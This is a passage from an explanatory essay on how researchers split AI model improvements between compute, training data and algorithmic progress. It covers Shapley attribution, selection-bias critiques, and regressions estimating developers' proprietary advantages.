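| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Ho and colleagues count the first two columns as compute scaling. Across all the pairs, they attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

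### From the 2018 Transformer to Gopher

Gopher is a large language model that DeepMind described about 3.2 years after the 2018 Transformer. The published shares imply that it had roughly 3,000 times as much training text. According to the equation, that much extra text multiplies the data term by 3,000^(−0.040) = 0.726, and 3.2 years of better methods multiply it by e^(−0.036 × 3.2) = 0.891. If the Transformer's data term is 100, the four combinations are:

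| | 2018 methods | 2021 methods |
|---|---|---|
| The Transformer's amount of text | 100 | 89.1 |
| Gopher's amount of text | 72.6 | 64.7 |

When the text is added first, it accounts for a reduction of 27.4 and the methods account for the remaining 7.9. When the methods change first, they account for 10.9 and the text for 24.4. The averages are 25.9 for text and 9.4 for methods. The data term accounts for 42.4 percent of the total predicted improvement, and dividing this in the same proportions gives the published figures of 31.1 percent for text and 11.3 percent for methods. The parameter term is divided the same way, but better methods shrink it by only about 1 percent, so the order hardly matters.

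Four factors with two values each give 16 recipes, and only two of these, the Transformer's and Gopher's, belong to real models. Nobody trained the 14 mixed recipes, such as a model trained on Gopher's amount of text with 2018 methods. Eight of the 14 combine the 2021 value for the use of data with the 2018 value for the use of parameters, or the reverse, which doesn't match the methods of any date. A developer could in principle train the other six. One of those is a model of Gopher's size trained on the Transformer's text, which would probably memorize much of it, and the equation has no term for memorization.

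The uncertainty of the coefficients affects the attribution more here than the order of the factors does. Methods account for 22 to 31 percent of the fall in the data term, depending on the order. The coefficient 0.036 has a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.080, and varying only that coefficient across the interval moves the methods' Shapley share of the fall from −2 to 45 percent.

### Factors that move together

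Suppose compute quadruples and test scores rise by 10 points every year. One equation could assign 8 points to each quadrupling of compute and 2 to each year of better methods, and another could assign 2 points to compute and 8 to methods. Both fit the data perfectly. The Shapley share of compute is 80 percent under the first equation and 20 percent under the second, and averaging over orders can't show which equation is right.

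Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers often introduced better algorithms and larger scale together, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Schooling and occupation cause a similar difficulty in wage studies when they are correlated. Models don't follow this trend exactly, so an analyst can compare, for example, a large and a small model from the same year. The split then depends on those departures.

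Their estimates for the two kinds of efficiency have the same problem. When they refitted the equation to resampled data, a high rate of progress in parameter use tended to come with a low rate in data use, and vice versa. The combined rate was more stable, so the data support a claim about algorithms as a whole better than they support the separate shares in the last two columns of the table.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection. The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, but some have better methods than others, and developers may choose how much compute and data to use based on how good their methods are.

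Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year, one using excellent methods and 10 billion tokens, the other using poor methods and 100 billion. An equation that doesn't account for the difference in methods will show no benefit from ten times as much data. It will then underestimate the value of data generally and attribute too much of the long-term improvement to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the equation will instead understate algorithmic progress. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible.

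Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

He also compares the fitted exponent for data, 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, so as a first estimate, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate ninefold.

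The difference in exponents is weaker evidence of selection than it looks, because the experimental equation includes a minimum loss that no amount of data can remove, and the equation used by Ho and colleagues doesn't. When part of the loss is irreducible, more data lowers the total loss by a smaller percentage, so an equation without a minimum will have a lower exponent even if there is no selection. Ho and colleagues tried adding a minimum and got similar exponents, but the estimated minimum for their main test was zero, so this doesn't settle the question. They attribute the difference mainly to the range of model sizes in their data.

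### The 22,000-fold estimate

The same equation implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate this to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. They caution that they didn't directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold.

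Experiments account for much less at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues combine their own measurements with published estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts layers to get a total of about 76-fold. Their extrapolation to the compute of leading models in 2023 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure, but it is too uncertain to contradict it.

The experiments also make the full ninefold correction hard to believe. It divides the yearly growth rate by nine, so if it held for all algorithmic progress, a 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in very small models, from only some of the innovations of the period.

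The equation also assumes that better methods multiply efficiency by the same amount at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well. The released models therefore can't show whether progress came from many separate inventions or from a few whose benefits grew with compute.

### A reassessment by the first author

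In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, reviewed this research in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. The views are his own, not the organization's. He calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says that published estimates of yearly efficiency gains, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

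Some of those estimates track how much compute successive models needed to reach a chosen level of performance, without fitting an equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that used this method as a check, found reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes the method as "quite unreliable" with so little data. The result also depends on the chosen level. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute for 88 percent halved every 0.7 months.

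Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from training after pretraining, so it isn't directly comparable with the roughly 3-fold rate in the earlier study. He now doubts that "algorithmic progress" is a good name for what the studies measure, because much of the gain may come from better data or from a few inventions that help more at larger scale. Patel and Han later found larger gains from data than from models in their small training runs.

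Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can cause a split to credit the wrong factor. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of that model's training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the benefit of the larger model's compute appears as a gain in efficiency.

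### Developers' proprietary techniques

Labs often keep their methods secret, so an analyst might instead ask how much better some companies' models are than their compute would suggest. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing, and fitted this regression:

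log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period terms measure progress shared by all developers, and the developer terms measure each company's lasting advantage. The remainder is what the equation can't explain about an individual model. The equation assumes that the terms add up, with no interactions in log-odds, so the order of the factors can't matter.

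Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. More precisely, compute accounts for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These are shares of each model's score, so they depend on what counts as zero, as the stage-by-stage shares of sycophancy did.

The appendix avoids that problem by dividing up the change in score between the two models, from 30.2 percent to 84.6 percent. The first column below gives the published result. The second is calculated from the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for the larger half of the major developers' models, where the coefficient on compute is 0.467.

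| Source of the change in log-odds | Coefficients from all models | Coefficients from larger models |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for about 115 percent of the rise in the first column and 68 percent in the second. It is the largest factor in both, but it explains the entire improvement only with the steeper slope, which comes from a sample that includes many small models. The −1.3 in the first column means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation predicted, relative to Llama 2 70B. This would happen if extra compute brings less benefit at large scale than the equation assumes.

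The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate. If the true figure were ten times lower, 0.8 in the first column would move from compute to the individual model. Such errors are plausible, because people often overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models, as the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

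Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from that source. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributes 1.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds implied by the two scores. But compute and the other published contributions don't add up to that rise, so the check contains an error.

### Efficiency differences within a company

In the regression, some developers appear to need far less compute than others to reach the same score. Microsoft's models appear about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from its Phi models, which Ho mentions as an example of training on synthetic data. If a larger model wrote that data, the calculation omits that model's compute. Mertens and colleagues define a company's secret sauce to include using such "teacher models".

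Differences between models from the same company are also large. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. This figure pools models from ten major developers, so it describes typical variation around a company's average rather than the gap between two particular models.

This variation comes from the regression's residual, which also includes the effects of fine-tuning, specialization for the test and errors in the compute figures. The equivalent difference in compute also depends on the slope used to convert it. A difference of 1.27 in log-odds equals a 41-fold difference in compute at a slope of 0.789, but about 530-fold at the slope for larger models and 14-fold at the slope for smaller ones. The result is good evidence that compute, date and developer leave a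 lot unexplained, but it only weakly supports the claim that a company could make a particular model 40 times as efficient.

### Compared with training new models

Released models provide evidence at a scale that few experimenters can afford. The largest model in the study by Mertens and colleagues used an estimated 10^27.6 operations, while Patel and Han's experiments went up to 10^19. Released models also reflect the recipes that developers chose and tuned, rather than an old recipe that a researcher has partly modernized. Once someone has collected the data, other analysts can test a different equation in minutes.

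The disadvantage is that nobody varied one factor while keeping the others fixed. Ho and colleagues say that their method can't give reliable results for specific innovations and that experiments are better for this. The method also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its perplexity (another way of expressing loss) on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so an analyst who didn't know about the change in data could mistake it for almost four years of better algorithms.

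A single yearly rate of progress can hide changes of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed set of data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An equation with one rate would average the two periods. Separate terms for each period would reveal the change, but wouldn't show whether compute, data or methods caused it.

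Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to behavior that developers shape later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so splitting a difference in it can't show how much a new reward contributed to sycophancy. An analyst could instead fit an equation to released models' sycophancy scores, but would need to know the data, fine-tuning set and reward used for each model. If companies usually changed all three at once, even complete records wouldn't be enough to separate their effects.

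To get around the selection problem, Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random in an experiment, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods. For example, a late delivery of chips might force a company to train a smaller model with the recipe it had already chosen. Comparing that model with the company's others would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of compute, though not of the separate changes within the recipe.
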